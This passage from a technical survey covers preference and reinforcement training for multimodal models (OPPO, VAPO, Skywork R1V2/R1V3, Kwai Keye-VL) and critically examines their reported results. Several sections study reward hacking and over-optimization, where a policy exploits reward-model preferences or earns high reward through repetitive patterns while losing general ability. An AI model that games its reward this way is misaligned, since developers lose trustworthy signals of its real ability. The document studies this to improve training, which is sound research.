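The last row is the best evidence in favour of comparing images. With well-chosen altered images, the comparison cut hallucinations much further than HII-DPO's own loss did. It also lowered SENTINEL's scores on the general tests by about a point. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the way the image loss lowers the probability of the whole chosen answer under the altered image, including the parts that are still true. If the kettle is masked, for example, the loss also lowers the probability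 of the words describing the toaster, which is still on the counter. A model trained this way may learn to write shorter, vaguer descriptions.

### Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization: adding a clearer image

Zou and colleagues started from cases in which a model attended to the right part of the image but still answered incorrectly. One model read a bus number as 720 instead of 727 while attending to the digits. When they enlarged the regions that a model already attended to, LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA rose from 49.3 to 58.1. Some of these errors must therefore come from using visible evidence poorly, although enlarging small text also makes it easier to read.

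Their training method, Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), uses three versions of each image. The clearer version $v_+$ enlarges the regions that matter for the question, $v$ is the original, and the poorer version $v_-$ has added noise. The image part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[s(v_+) - s(v)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[s(v) - s(v_-)]\big)$$

where $s$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer. The second term is mDPO's image loss. The first asks for more confidence in a correct answer when the evidence is clearer, and here neither image is badly damaged. OPPO adds this to the DPO loss, along with terms that give extra weight to the words on which the two answers differ and limit drift from the reference model.

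The team trained three models on 8,000 pairs. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | mDPO | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | 54.7 | 58.1 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| | AMBER | 40.4 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Object HalBench | 11.3 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| | AMBER | 49.7 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Object HalBench | 40.7 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
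| | AMBER | 21.1 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

OPPO does best in every row, but the LLaVA-1.5 comparison is doubtful. Zou and colleagues report re-evaluating the baselines in one pipeline, yet seven of their eight mDPO figures for this model across MMHal-Bench, AMBER and Object HalBench are identical to those in the mDPO paper, whose model was trained on different data. On Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the three models, mDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO, and OPPO's advantage was small. Large gains on LLaVA-1.5, the main test model for all these methods, may not carry over to newer models.

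In an ablation on LLaVA-NeXT, removing the image comparisons raised the Object HalBench hallucination rate from 4.3% to 9.0%, the same as for plain DPO. Much of the benefit depends on enlarging the right region. When the team shifted the enlarged regions at random, so that the "clearer" image often magnified something irrelevant, the rate was 7.5%.

All of these methods lowered the score on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images with long instructions. The base model scored 43.5, compared with 29.0 after DPO, 27.8 after mDPO and 31.6 after OPPO. These drops of 12 to 16 points are larger than most of the improvements in hallucination on Qwen2.5-VL. Zou and colleagues suspect that training against hallucination weakened the models' ability to follow long instructions.

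### When longer reasoning loses sight of the image

Object HalBench and AMBER's description task measure whether a model invents objects. Reasoning also requires the model to keep using information from the image over many steps, and the results above give little reason to expect that inventing fewer objects will improve a model's reasoning. In the OPPO experiments, every method's MMMU score stayed within a point of the base model's, and PEA-DPO's score fell.

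Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted the chains of thought of three multimodal reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. As the reasoning went on, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and on HallusionBench, a test built around misleading images, it ended more than two points below its peak.

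The team then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. In most of the perception errors, the model answered correctly when stopped at some earlier point in its reasoning. Testing many stopping points inflates this count, because it gives the model many chances to guess correctly. With a single fixed cut, between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors were recoverable, with higher rates for cuts at 60% and 80% of the chain than for earlier ones.

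Tian and colleagues call the cause visual forgetting. In an example they traced, the share of attention on the image dropped steadily as the reasoning went on. Showing the image again at four points during the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. This is more convincing evidence than the attention measurements because it changes the suspected cause. Attention alone is a poor training target. When the team rewarded the model directly for attending to the image, average accuracy across six tests rose only from 51.6 to 51.8.

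### VAPO: checking perception during reasoning

Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO) adds a perception reward to GRPO. Before training, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each image, half true and half false, without seeing the question. During training, the model writes five answers to each question. VAPO picks 20 points in each chain of thought, and at each point asks the model whether one of the claims is true. These checks don't become part of the answer.

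If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and $a_k/T$ is the position of check $k$ as a fraction of the chain, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

A check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because that is where perception is weakest. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{perc}}$$

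with $R_{\text{acc}}$ for a correct answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ for the right format. Only correct answers earn the perception reward, so the model can't gain by writing a trivially short chain that keeps the image fresh but gets the question wrong.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so VAPO's perception reward can have a large effect despite its weight of 0.1. On questions that the model already answers correctly, this reward becomes the whole training signal. Suppose all five answers in a group are correct and well formatted, four with a perception reward of 0.9 and one with 0.5. Under plain GRPO, the model would learn nothing from this group. With VAPO, the four get an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth gets −2, and these numbers would be the same with a weight of 0.01.

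The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 questions.

| Test | Before | GRPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 40.7 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| MathVista | 62.3 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| MMMU | 52.7 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| MMStar | 54.9 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| HallusionBench | 50.0 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 46.3 | 51.5 | 55.9 |

VAPO improves scores on mathematics tests as much as on tests that depend more on perception. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.8 on six tests with VAPO, against 64.9 with GRPO. As Qwen2.5-VL's chain of reasoning went on, the accuracy of its judgments fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, before training but stayed around 90% after VAPO. Showing the image again during reasoning no longer helped the trained model, as one would expect if VAPO had already fixed the problem that this addresses.

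GPT-5's claims also add information about the images, so Tian and colleagues tested whether that explained the gain. In smaller runs on 5,000 questions, GRPO averaged 49.0. Adding five claims per image as ordinary training questions gave 49.3, while using the same claims for checks during reasoning gave 51.0. VAPO reached 52.5 with 20 claims from GPT-5 and 51.9 when the model wrote its own. These results are strong evidence that the checks themselves help. But the chains in these experiments averaged under 300 tokens, so it is unclear how well the method works on chains of several thousand.

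Unlike VAPO, some methods bring mDPO's comparison of two images into online training. In *RAVEC*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the HII-DPO team, warn that a model's reaction to a damaged image may be unrelated to whether its answer is right. Their method pixelates the region that contains the evidence and measures how this changes the prediction of each next token. It reinforces a change only if the change agrees with the reward for that answer and with the training signal from other questions. Across ten tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.0 with RAVEC and 59.6 with GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter version averaged 54.4 and 51.8. Pixelating regions taken from other images lowered the smaller model's average on eight tests by 0.8 points, and removing the agreement checks lowered it by 1.2.

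## Skywork R1V2: a reward model, MPO and GRPO combined

The Chinese company Skywork AI released Skywork R1V2, a 38-billion-parameter model, in April 2025. It trained the model first with MPO, on stored pairs, and then with GRPO, on answers the model had just written. Chris and colleagues had noticed that training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at ordinary image questions and more prone to hallucination, and they hoped that combining the two methods would avoid this. Both stages rely on a separate reward model, Skywork-VL Reward.

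### Attaching an image encoder to a reasoning model

R1V2 joins two existing models, the image encoder InternViT-6B and the text-only reasoning model QwQ-32B, through a small adapter called the connector.

*Skywork R1V* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which needed a lot of SFT. The team trained the adapter on 2 million examples with an ordinary language model, moved it to a reasoning model of the same architecture, and then ran SFT five more times. The last four runs used examples that a reward model scored highly, plus those that the previous run's model had got wrong. The minimum score rose from 2 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The team then finished training with GRPO.

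R1V2 has no SFT stage. Chris and colleagues cite evidence that SFT can weaken later reinforcement learning, and they accept slightly poorer general image understanding to preserve QwQ-32B's reasoning.

Training only the adapter gave 73.6 on MMMU, while training it together with the language model gave 72.1 and training it together with the encoder gave 72.3. The adapter-only scores match the final model's on all three tests in this comparison, so the language model inside R1V2 is probably QwQ-32B, unchanged. If so, post-training cannot have affected R1V2's score of 78.9 on AIME 2024, because text-only questions don't pass through the adapter.

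### How Skywork-VL Reward learns to score answers

Most of MMPR's pairs come from checking final answers against an answer key, which does not distinguish a clear solution from a rambling one that reaches the same result. A reward model scores the whole response. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest with the usual pairwise loss, first on comparisons with images and then on a mixture that included text-only comparisons.

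The training data came from three public datasets, one of them from RLAIF-V. Removing duplicates and unclear verdicts left about 200,000 pairs. The team trained a provisional reward model on these pairs and used it to find weak ones. If the chosen answer scored low, or the two answers scored nearly the same, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. This left 150,000 pairs.

Human annotators supplied about 50,000 more comparisons, mostly in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Some of the answers they judged came from Skywork R1V. Slightly more than half came from a two-step process in which an InternVL model described the image and a text-only DeepSeek R1 model reasoned from the description. The final set has about 190,000 comparisons, 70% of them with images.

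Having GPT-4o rewrite weak answers makes the pairs clearer, but the reward model could learn to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of better content. Wang and colleagues did not test for this. Human-written corrections seem to have caused a similar problem in the RLAIF-V experiments.

VL-RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table compares Skywork-VL Reward with its base model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), GPT-4o, and a later reward model from *BaseReward* (2025) that starts from the same base model.

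| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| BaseReward | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 82.2 |

Skywork-VL Reward had the best overall score in its team's comparison, mainly because it is good at spotting hallucinations. In reasoning, the skill that R1V2 most needed it to judge, it scored slightly below the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 11 points above guessing. Model size does not explain the low reasoning score, since BaseReward did much better and the 7-billion-parameter reward model in *Learning What Matters* (2026) scored 69.1.

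Two published examples show Skywork-VL Reward penalizing repetition. In the first, two solutions to a question about the area of a circular sector reach the same option. One scores 5.86, and the other, which repeatedly rechecks the same fraction, scores −15.5. The higher-scoring solution also rechecks itself several times, so the reward model does not seem to penalize all checking. In the second example, a correct answer to a chart question lists the same percentages twice and scores −10.36. Two hand-picked examples cannot show how reliably the model penalizes repetition.

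### What the reward model adds to MPO

Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to create preference data, then trained the base model of R1V2 on it with MPO. The MPO loss is the weighted sum of three losses used for InternVL2. The MathVista score rose from 69.2 to 73.5, compared with 71.2 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the judge and 71.8 when InternVL3-8B was.

The same 7-billion-parameter model achieved almost half of the 4.3-point gain without any reward training, and reward training added the remaining 2.3 points. These figures come from one test with one score per judge. The team doesn't report how many pairs it used or how it sampled the answers, so the result is hard to compare with MPO on MMPR.

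### GRPO with three rewards

After MPO, R1V2 goes through GRPO, where each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. The reward is a sum of three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{rule}} + r_\theta + r_{\text{format}}$$

The first part of the reward checks the answer against rules, the second is the score from Skywork-VL Reward, and the third checks that the model put its reasoning and final answer in the required format. The preference score is meant to limit what Chris and colleagues call the alignment tax, a loss of ability that alignment training can cause.

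The total reward depends heavily on the scale of the preference score. If correctness and format are worth one point each, the repetitive but correct chart answer would total $1 - 10.36 + 1 = -8.36$. A wrong answer in the right format with a preference score of 0 would total 1, so GRPO would favour the wrong answer. Any workable version must rescale or limit the preference score, but the paper gives only the plain sum.

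### Vanishing advantages

With a reward for correctness alone, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, a problem that Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, call vanishing advantages. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per question, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% if the model's success rate on the question is 50%, 57% if it is 90%, and 8% if it is 99%. As the model improves on its training questions, it can therefore learn from fewer of them. In R1V2's training, the share of useful samples fell from about 60% to under 40%. In the VL-Rethinker experiments, it fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 training steps for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each batch then contains far fewer useful answers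 than its nominal size, so each update is noisier.

R1V2's preference score should have prevented most of this. Because the score is continuous, eight correct answers would almost never receive exactly the same total reward, so their advantages would not be zero. The reported drop suggests that the team counted useful samples by correctness alone or that the preference score had little influence, but the paper does not specify which.

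### The Selective Sample Buffer

Chris and colleagues responded with the Selective Sample Buffer (SSB), which stores answers with non-zero advantages and reuses them in later updates. It closely follows the replay method in VL-Rethinker, which first removes the zero-advantage answers from a batch and then fills the empty places from the buffer. The chance of drawing stored answer $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{|A_j|^\alpha}{\sum_k |A_k|^\alpha}$$

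where $A_j$ is the answer's advantage and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours large advantages. In a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer's advantage is three times the size of each correct one's, so with $\alpha = 1$ it is three times as likely to come back. Replay therefore concentrates on rare mistakes on easy questions and rare successes on hard ones.

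Reused answers come from an earlier version of the policy, so they gradually become less like what the model would write now. Wang and colleagues limit this by emptying their buffer after every 1,024 questions. The Skywork team also used SSB before training to select prompts that give mixed results, which they say improved early training efficiency by more than 10%.

SSB kept the share of useful samples above 60% but hardly changed the final scores. MMMU rose from 73.4 to 73.6, about two questions out of 900, and MathVista stayed at 74.0. Chris and colleagues write that SSB matches full training with a fraction of the samples, but they publish no learning curves to support this.

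Replay helped more in VL-Rethinker's 7-billion-parameter experiments. Plain GRPO averaged 42.7 over five tests, GRPO without the zero-advantage answers averaged 43.5, and GRPO with replay averaged 45.2. R1V2 had less to gain from replay, since its whole GRPO stage added only 0.4 points on MMMU after MPO.

### SFT, MPO, and MPO followed by GRPO

The main comparison in the R1V2 paper covers three ways of training the model. OlympiadBench consists of problems from science and mathematics olympiads.

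| Measure | SFT | MPO | MPO, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.1% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| MMMU | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement over SFT comes from MPO. GRPO's clearest gain is 2.0 points on OlympiadBench, and it adds half a point or less on MMMU and MathVista. GRPO also raises the hallucination rate by 0.4 points, which is weak support for the team's claim that strong reinforcement of visual reasoning causes hallucination. The team suggests, without testing it, that such reasoning makes the model fill in more of what lies between the visual elements of its input.

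If MPO and GRPO trained only the adapter, the language model's text-only ability stayed the same. The drop in the AIME score to 70.0 after SFT would then mean that the SFT run also changed the language model. In that case, the three runs would differ in which parameters they trained as well as in the loss, which could explain some of SFT's apparent weakness.

The paper's hallucination figures are inconsistent. In the text, the rate falls from 18.4% after SFT to 8.7% with the full method, an improvement of 9.7 points. In the table, it falls from 12.1% to 9.1%, an improvement of 3.0 points, and 8.7% is the rate for MPO alone. The paper also does not name the test used to measure these rates.

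Chris and colleagues also write that MPO substantially reduced repetitive reasoning, but they don't report how often it occurred. The claim is plausible because MPO nearly eliminated unparsable answers in InternVL2, and Skywork-VL Reward gives repetitive text low scores. Still, an early internal version of R1V2 produced enough rambling or mixed-language text that the team had to filter its outputs before training R1V3 on them.

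The table has no run with GRPO alone, so it can't show whether MPO is a necessary first step. InternVL3.5 later reported a comparison of this kind, using GSPO for the online stage.

R1V2 did well for its size at the time. It scored 62.6 on OlympiadBench, compared with 40.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 73.6 on MMMU, compared with 70.2. On MathVista, however, it scored 74.0, slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-72B (74.8) and InternVL3-38B (75.1).

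### When more preference training makes the model worse

The most useful experiment in the paper may be a short one on how long to run MPO. Chris and colleagues trained with three values of a threshold that they do not define. It is probably the minimum gap in reward-model score between the chosen and rejected answers. An absolute minimum is less likely, because the better sector solution, at 5.86, would fail even the lowest threshold of 7. They report these results:

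| Threshold | Training step | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,420 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 750 | 73.6 | |
| 10 | 2,420 | 68.9 | |
| 15 | 420 | 72.6 | 73.3 |

With a threshold of 10, the MMMU score peaked at step 750 and was 4.7 points lower at step 2,420. The peak equals the final model's score after GRPO. Stopping MPO at the right step raised the MMMU score far more than adding GRPO did, although choosing that step by its test score inflates the result.

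Chris and colleagues conclude that higher thresholds lead to better and more stable training. This does not follow from their results, because they report threshold 15 at step 420 and threshold 7 at step 2,420. The run with threshold 15 might also have declined if it had continued that long. Only thresholds 7 and 10 are compared at the same step, and threshold 10 scores 1.1 points higher on MMMU. The conclusion may well be right, since pairs with large reward differences also worked best in the rubric experiments at Huawei.

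The team attributes the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy fits the reward model's preferences at the expense of general ability. This is also called over-optimization, and it can happen even with DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained text models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses. They measured each model's win rate by having GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's own. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

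A formula from earlier work on RLHF fits this curve well. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to the data, the expected quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, so a policy that goes well past the peak can lose everything it gained.

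Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well. A developer watching only these numbers would not know when to stop training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern of over-optimization across alignment methods and model sizes.

The R1V2 runs fit this pattern but do not prove the cause. The strongest evidence would be a reward-model score that kept rising while MMMU fell, but the team does not report one. MMMU tests university-level knowledge, which a model can also lose through ordinary forgetting. DPO can also lower the probability of good answers even if the reward model has no flaws.

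In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers reduces over-optimization. They used small text models, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Over four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and running PPO, over-optimization shrank but did not disappear. For most variants, the gains levelled off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the preference pairs from all previous rounds worked best.

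Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, while restarting from the SFT model was safer but left less room to improve. The R1V2 paper does not mention retraining Skywork-VL Reward between MPO and GRPO, so any error in the reward model that the policy learned to exploit during MPO could still earn it a reward during GRPO.

### What Skywork-R1V3 kept and dropped

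Shen, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, describe a successor that keeps GRPO but changes most of what surrounds it.

| | R1V2 | R1V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | InternViT-6B joined to QwQ-32B | InternVL-38B |
| SFT before preference or reinforcement learning | None | About 12,000 solutions written by R1V2 |
| MPO | Yes | No |
| GRPO reward | Correctness, preference and format | Correctness (80%) and format (20%) |
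| Role of Skywork-VL Reward | Guides MPO and scores answers in GRPO | Helps filter the SFT data |
| After GRPO | Nothing further | SFT of the connector on 10,000 examples from 20 subjects |

R1V3 scored 76.0 on MMMU and 77.1 on MathVista, compared with 73.6 and 74.0 for R1V2. The starting model changed too, so the scores don't show that dropping MPO helped. InternVL's own post-training includes MPO, so R1V3 may have inherited some of its benefits.

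Shen and colleagues reintroduced SFT because the model did not develop long chains of thought through reinforcement learning alone, but they still found it a poor substitute for GRPO. They compared the two methods by training the same starting model on mathematics. GRPO raised the MathVista score from 71.3 to 77.2 and the MMMU score from 68.1 to 74.5. SFT on solutions from the finished R1V3 raised MathVista to 75.9 but lowered MMMU to 65.4.

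Training the connector was essential during GRPO. When the team froze it and trained the other parts, the reward dropped sharply and the model produced meaningless repetition. Repetitive collapse can therefore come from a mismatch between the image encoder and the language model as well as from a preference loss. Later SFT of the connector alone raised the MMMU score from 74.5 to 76.0, whereas also training the encoder and the language model lowered it to 69.7.

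To address vanishing advantages, the team also tried dynamic sampling, another way to avoid prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. It stabilized training but did not improve validation results. Training reward was a poor basis for choosing which version of the model to keep, since some versions earned high rewards by repeating familiar patterns. The team instead looked at how uncertain the model was at words such as "Wait", where its reasoning might change direction. Greater uncertainty at these words correlated with higher MMMU accuracy.

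R1V3 also inherited an error from R1V2. On 47 of the 900 MMMU questions, its reasoning states that the model cannot see the image, but then uses what the image shows. Accuracy on these questions was 51.1%, compared with 77.3% on the rest. Shen and colleagues think that the false statement disrupts the reasoning, but the statement could also be more likely to appear on harder questions.

The next model in the series, *Skywork-R1V4* (2025), dropped reinforcement learning altogether because the team considered it costly and unstable. The model learned to crop images and search the web through SFT on fewer than 30,000 examples.

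## Kwai Keye-VL: repeated rounds of MPO against repetition and faulty reasoning

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou ran MPO both before and after GRPO to train Keye-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model for videos and images, whereas Skywork AI ran it only once, before GRPO. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (July 2025) describes a final step called iterative alignment, which repeats MPO for several rounds on the model's own answers. The aim is to remove the repetitive collapse and faulty logic that remain after reinforcement learning, and to teach the model when a question needs long reasoning.

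The team built Keye-VL from Qwen3-8B, a text model, and SigLIP, an image encoder. After pre-training on more than 600 billion tokens, post-training has five steps:

| Step | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | Selected from over 5 million questions with answers | Following instructions |
| 2. First MPO stage | 580,000 samples | Better answers without written-out reasoning |
| 3. CoT cold start | 680,000 examples, about half without reasoning | Learning several ways of answering |
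| 4. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Perception, reasoning, mathematics, short videos and code use | More accurate answers in every mode |
| 5. Iterative alignment | The model's own answers, scored by rules and by other models | Less repetition, sounder logic, better choice of mode |

The cold start introduces four answering modes, in which Keye-VL answers directly, reasons first, chooses between these two itself, or writes code that crops, rotates or enlarges the image. In the GRPO step, other multimodal models supply the reward by scoring whether the result is correct and consistent with the reasoning, so faulty logic already lowers the reward before iterative alignment begins. The team mentions no penalty for repetition in that step.

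### Data for the first MPO stage

| Source | Samples | How the team made the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source preference data | 400,000 | Removed duplicates and filtered the rest |
| Rebuilt pairs | 50,000 | Kept correct answers from datasets such as MM-RLHF and MMPR, and sampled new wrong ones from open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Self-improvement | 10,000 | Found tasks that the SFT model did badly, then paired the SFT target with a low-scoring answer from the model |
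| Text only | 90,000 | Used in-house pairs |
| Human-ranked | 30,000 | Had people rank answers from open and commercial models |

Only the 10,000 self-improvement samples, under 2% of the total, clearly contain Keye-VL's own answers, and only as rejected answers, so the first stage is almost entirely offline training on other models' text. In the rebuilt pairs, the two answers come from different sources, so Keye-VL could learn to recognize Qwen2.5-VL's style instead of its mistakes. Iterative alignment avoids both problems by taking both answers from Keye-VL itself.

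The team checked its data for leaked test questions and found that MMPR overlaps with several benchmarks. It counted 3,143 MMPR samples that closely resemble MathVista questions and 2,009 that resemble MMStar questions, and removed such samples from its own training set. The text similarity threshold was lenient, so some matches may have the same image but a different question. Familiarity with the test images may still explain part of InternVL2's MathVista gain after training on MMPR. The comparison between MPO and SFT is less affected because both used the same data.

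### One round of iterative alignment

The prompts cover instruction following, text recognition, mathematics, charts, counting, safety and a few other areas. A round works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Check each answer by rule for repetition and for compliance with instructions, such as the required format.
3. Have other multimodal models score the reasoning.
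4. Rank the answers and pair a good one with a bad one.
5. Update the model with MPO on these pairs, then start the next round.

Step 1 involves a guess because the Keye team's description is ambiguous. The team writes that the answers come from the model produced by reinforcement learning, and that training then runs for multiple iterations "on the candidate dataset". Each round could sample new answers from the updated model or pick new pairs from one stored collection. Only new answers would show which mistakes the model still makes after the previous round.

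This invented example assumes that the model writes new answers in each round. A clip shows a street vendor whose sign lists skewers at 8 yuan each. A customer takes three and pays with a 50-yuan note. The question is how much change she should get, and the correct answer is 26 yuan. The model writes four answers per round, and a judge scores each from 0 to 10.

| Round | Answer | Rules | Judge | Use |
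|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three skewers at 8 yuan cost 24, so the change is 26 | Pass | 9 | Chosen |
| 1 | Starts correctly, then repeats a sentence about checking the price until the length limit | Fail | 2 | Rejected |
| 1 | Three skewers at 8 yuan cost 24, so the change is 36 | Pass | 3 | |
| 1 | Four skewers at 6 yuan cost 24, so the change is 26 | Pass | 8 | |
| 2 | Three skewers at 8 yuan cost 24, so the change is 26, in one short line | Pass | 8 | |
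| 2 | Three skewers at 8 yuan cost 24, so the change is 36 | Pass | 3 | Rejected |
| 2 | Four skewers at 6 yuan cost 24, so the change is 26, with a long explanation | Pass | 9 | Chosen |
| 2 | Re-examines the price six times in different words, then answers 26 | Pass | 7 | |

The first round trains the model against the looping answer. In the second round, no answer loops word for word, so the answer with the subtraction error becomes the worst. But the judge overlooks the misread sign and prefers the longer explanation, so MPO makes that answer more likely even though its price and number of skewers are wrong. The answer that keeps re-examining the price passes the repetition rule because its wording changes each time.

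### What a repetition rule can miss

A rule suits looping answers because a program can detect them by counting repeated passages in the text, without the video or the correct answer. The Keye team does not publish its rule, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) defines a looping answer from a text model as one in which the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times.

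Such a rule detects short loops much sooner than long ones. A repeated phrase of 10 tokens triggers it after about 220 tokens, but a repeated paragraph of 400 tokens triggers it only after about 7,600. If the length limit is 4,000 tokens, the rule misses the repeated paragraph. Lowering the count would catch it, but might also reject legitimate repetition in code, tables or recurring decimals.

Repeated ideas are harder to detect than repeated words. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that text-only reasoning models often circle through the same ideas in different words before they start repeating themselves exactly. In one of the Keye team's examples, the model counts the single-coloured routes between two stations on a subway map. It goes through the colours, then returns to the same check several times in slightly different words before answering. The team presents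 this rechecking as a reflective ability learned through reinforcement learning. It may be, but a rule that counts repeated words cannot distinguish useful checking from the start of a loop.

The way the answers are sampled also affects how many of them loop. Getting different answers to one prompt requires some randomness, and Pipis and colleagues found that looping mostly disappears when randomness is high. The collected answers may therefore contain few loops even if the model often loops for users who run it with low randomness. The Keye team does not report its sampling settings.

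Qwen3-8B, the language model in Keye-VL, could loop before Kuaishou trained it. Duan and colleagues built a test of 700 text tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Qwen3-8B looped on 29.3% of them, but on only 2.5% of a sample of ordinary hard questions. It looped by repeating statements, rather than digits, in 10.4% of its answers to the 700 tasks, compared with 1.7% for the base version without reasoning training. Kuaishou's later training changed all of the model's parameters, so these rates show only that the concern about repetition was reasonable.

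Even a loop that the rule catches may be a poor rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that trivially wrong rejected answers contribute uninformative gradients. Loops have a related problem, because the model becomes almost certain of each next token once a loop starts. The gradient on a token's score is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At $p = 0.9999$ it is 5,000 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, so thousands of looping tokens can contribute as little gradient as one uncertain token. The DPO part of the loss then acts mainly on the text before the loop, much of which may be correct. The SFT part helps here if the chosen answer contains the same correct steps.

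### What a model judge can miss

A repetition rule can't detect an error like "50 minus 24 is 36", because nothing in the wording shows that it is wrong. If the correct answer is known, a program can check the final result against it, but this doesn't test the reasoning. In *Do You See Me* (2025), human annotators examined answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found a visual perception error in 29.0% of those with a correct final result. Detecting such errors requires a judge that can follow the argument and look at the picture.

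Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, tested how well models do this. Each judge chose the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The first two result columns cover pairs of short chains of thought, one right and one wrong. The last two cover pairs made up of a correct answer and a version into which the researchers had inserted an error.

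| Judge | Same model wrote both | Different models | Bare correct answer against wrong reasoning | Inserted perception error | Inserted logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 87.2 | 23.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 90.3 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 80.8 | 2.7 | 90.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 54.8 | 58.4 |

Natural chains of thought are hardest to compare when one model writes all the answers, as in iterative alignment. Because the answers are similar in style, the trained model can't use style as a shortcut, but the judge also has fewer clues. Strong judges did very well on inserted errors, which suggests that they can follow an argument, but these errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, especially next to a copy without the error.

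The scores in the middle column are very low partly because Chen and colleagues used difficult questions, for which none of their answer-writing models had produced correct reasoning. Even so, most judges almost always preferred a detailed wrong argument to a bare correct answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which judges favour plausible wording over what the image shows. The misread price sign is an error of this kind.

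The Keye team does not name its judges for this step. It acknowledges that using another multimodal model directly as a reward model limits reliability and requires more computation. For the successor described in *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the team trained its own reward model and corrected that model's preference for longer answers.

### Learning when to reason

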